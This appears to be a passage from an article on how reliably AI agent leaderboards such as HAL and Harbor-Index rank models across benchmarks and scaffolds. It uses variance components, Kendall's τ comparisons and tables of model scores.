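In their estimates for the pooled data, the variance in squared log-odds is about 0.61 for models, 0.27 for the match between model and benchmark, 0.13 for the match between model and scaffold, and 0.30 for the three-way match of model, scaffold and benchmark. With unlimited tasks, one benchmark in one scaffold would give a reliability of 0.46. Adding a second scaffold would raise this to 0.56, while using nine benchmarks in one scaffold would raise it to 0.76. Nine benchmarks in two scaffolds would give 0.84. New benchmarks help more than new scaffolds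 here because they reduce the two largest sources of error, the model-benchmark match and the three-way match.

The gain applies only to the broad question. A team choosing a model to fix bugs doesn't need its ranking to hold for web browsing, and adding AssistantBench would make the result less relevant to that team.

Pooling can also save money. HAL's full set of tests costs more than $47,000 in this analysis. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an even allocation of tasks would be about as reliable for $19,000, and that about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. To check this, they drew random samples of tasks 500 times. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the rank correlation with the full leaderboard averaged 0.93, and the same model came first in 83% of the samples. A small test can therefore reproduce HAL's ranking, including any distortion that HAL's scaffolds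 cause.

### Agreement with outside benchmarks

The pooled analysis ranks models after adjusting for the tasks and scaffolds each one was tested with. Hardy and colleagues compared both this ranking and each model's plain average score on HAL with four benchmarks outside HAL. When an outside benchmark was a version of SWE-bench or TAU-bench, they left out HAL's own results on that test.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

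| Outside benchmark | Models | Plain average | Adjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Mean | | 0.46 | 0.79 |

The mean share of pairs in the same order rises from about 73% to about 89%, but three of the comparisons have only six or seven models. On τ²-bench, the number of matching pairs rises from 10 to 14 out of 15. All four differences are in the same direction, but each one's 95% interval includes zero. An analysis that combined 52 results gave 0.63 for the adjusted ranking and 0.43 for the plain average.

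The plain average is also a weak baseline, because only nine of the 54 models ran on all nine benchmarks, and a model that ran mostly on the easier ones gets a higher average. Correcting for the difficulty of each benchmark might achieve much of the same improvement, without estimating how models and scaffolds interact.

### Harbor-Index

Hardy and colleagues repeated the pooled analysis on a second set of data. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks to run in Harbor, the evaluation harness behind Terminal-Bench. To build Harbor-Index, they kept tasks on which three leading models had succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts, then removed or repaired faulty ones. Human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Harbor-Index contains 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks.

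Nine models attempted each task once in Terminus-2 and once in another scaffold:

| Model | Other scaffold | Score there | Score in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 13.4% | 11.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude Code | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Claude Code | 4.9% | 4.9% |
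| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Claude Code | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns. Only MiniMax M3 moves past other models, and its two scores differ by just two tasks. The first three models scored higher in their native scaffolds, while GLM, Kimi and MiniMax scored slightly lower in Claude Code, but the gaps between the leading models were large enough to keep them in order. Only GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, so the results can't show whether Codex is a better scaffold in general or just suits that model.

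Hardy and colleagues used the 13 benchmarks that have at least three tasks in Harbor-Index, and again found that adding benchmarks helps more than adding tasks from one benchmark. This is weak confirmation, because the estimated reliability fell when they required four or five tasks per benchmark instead of three. They suspect it fell partly because the tasks were deliberately chosen to be hard.

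A much larger experiment by Shi and colleagues seems to show that scaffolds don't matter much. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, in Terminus-2 and a native scaffold. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. In the HAL data, by contrast, models and scaffolds contribute about equally (standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.79), though the 95% interval for scaffolds runs from 0.06 to 1.74.

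The choice of models partly explains this. The eight range from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so large differences between them are unsurprising. The four scaffolds are all well maintained, while some of HAL's worked badly with certain models. The figure of 5.2 compares only overall effects, so it doesn't rule out a large interaction between model and scaffold.

### How far to trust the estimates

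HAL has results for 287 of the 1,134 possible pairings of its 54 models with its 21 combinations of benchmark and scaffold, or about a quarter. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. To connect the rest of the data, the analysis relies on the HAL generalist scaffold, which eight benchmarks share, and on the nine models that ran on every benchmark.

The gaps matter most for σ²MA, which can be estimated only from models that ran in more than one scaffold. USACO had one such model, and SWE-bench Verified Mini had two. On the latter, Kapoor and colleagues published results in both scaffolds for 12 configurations, so the data set seems to lack many of those results.

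Where the data say little, the estimates depend on the statistical method. Hardy and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which begins with a mild assumption (a prior) about the size of every component. They also list the components from a conventional fit without priors. Putting those into the formula for one scaffold gives a second set of reliabilities:

| Benchmark | Models in both scaffolds | Bayesian estimate | Conventional fit |
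|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 13 of 21 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| AssistantBench | 12 of 18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Online Mind2Web | 10 of 13 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 of 24 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| USACO | 1 of 13 | 0.38 | 0 |

Both methods find low reliability on GAIA, AssistantBench and Online Mind2Web, the three benchmarks where most models ran in both scaffolds. The finding that HAL ranks models less reliably than systems is therefore well supported for these three. It has hardly been tested for SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO, where the reliability could have almost any value.

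*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) provides the complete grid of models and scaffolds that HAL lacks. The study ran five open models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 rollouts. The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores, and no scaffold was best for every model and kind of task. For instance, a Gemma model correctly answered 49% of questions about long patient histories in the ZeroClaw scaffold and 77% in Codex. The quarter overstates how much of the variance could change a ranking of models, because it includes effects that a scaffold has on every model equally.

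HAL also rarely repeated a run, so Hardy and colleagues can't separate run-to-run variance from effects specific to one combination of model, task and scaffold. Their model sets the remainder to π²/3, or about 3.29, the standard value for this type of analysis, rather than estimating it. This matters little for the main conclusions, because the remainder is divided by the number of tasks, n_i, which is at least 50 for most of the benchmarks.

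The assumption that scaffolds are a random sample is harder to defend. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others*, a medical application of the same theory, counts conditions as random if the researchers could exchange them for any other set of the same size. HAL's scaffolds fail this test on most benchmarks, where HAL compares one general scaffold with one or two that developers built for that benchmark. Two good coding agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, might give more similar results. Hardy and colleagues limit their claims to scaffolds like those in the data, and acknowledge that developers often design scaffolds and benchmarks together.

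Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the leaderboard in the invented example listed only leading models of similar ability, so that σ²M were 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability with 50 tasks and two scaffolds would fall from 0.69 to 0.36, even with the same measurement error. With few models, the estimate of σ²M is also uncertain. Its standard error with 13 models is about 40% of its value (√(2/12)), even if the test measures each model perfectly. Gringras did a similar analysis of safety benchmarks with six models and estimated a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

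The scale used to measure variance can also make a benchmark look more reliable. Hardy and colleagues use log-odds, where a rise from 1% to 4% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 80%. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, so the benchmark's reliability of 0.811 rests on small differences between low scores.

Finally, a reliable ranking can still be wrong. The study's list of scaffolds includes the TAU-bench scaffold whose results Kapoor and colleagues discarded because its examples came from the test. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowers the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark, mainly because the CORE-Agent scaffold separates models so clearly. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points lower with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. The analysis treats clear, repeated differences between models as evidence of ability, and it can't detect when a scaffold is holding a model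 back.

### What a leaderboard with one scaffold can estimate

The bash-only track runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, so any effect the scaffold has equally on all models cancels out when they are compared. With enough tasks, such a leaderboard can rank models very reliably within that scaffold. If an evaluator cares only about performance in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold is a fixed condition rather than a sample from a wider set, and how well each model suits it is part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

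A leaderboard that uses one scaffold can't show how well its ranking would carry over to other scaffolds, because its data reveal only the sum of σ²M and σ²MA. In the invented example, the sum is 1.8, and 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.95 within the scaffold. If σ²M is 1 and σ²MA is 0.8, the reliability of the same ranking as a ranking of models in general is 0.53. If σ²M is 1.7 and σ²MA is 0.1, it is 0.90. The leaderboard would look the same in both cases, and adding tasks or repeating runs wouldn't distinguish them.

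The operator could estimate σ²MA by running some of the models in a second scaffold. With ten models, the standard error would be about half of σ²MA (√(2/9)) if task noise is small. That is imprecise, but probably good enough to tell a σ²MA of 0.8 from one of 0.1 for that pair of scaffolds.
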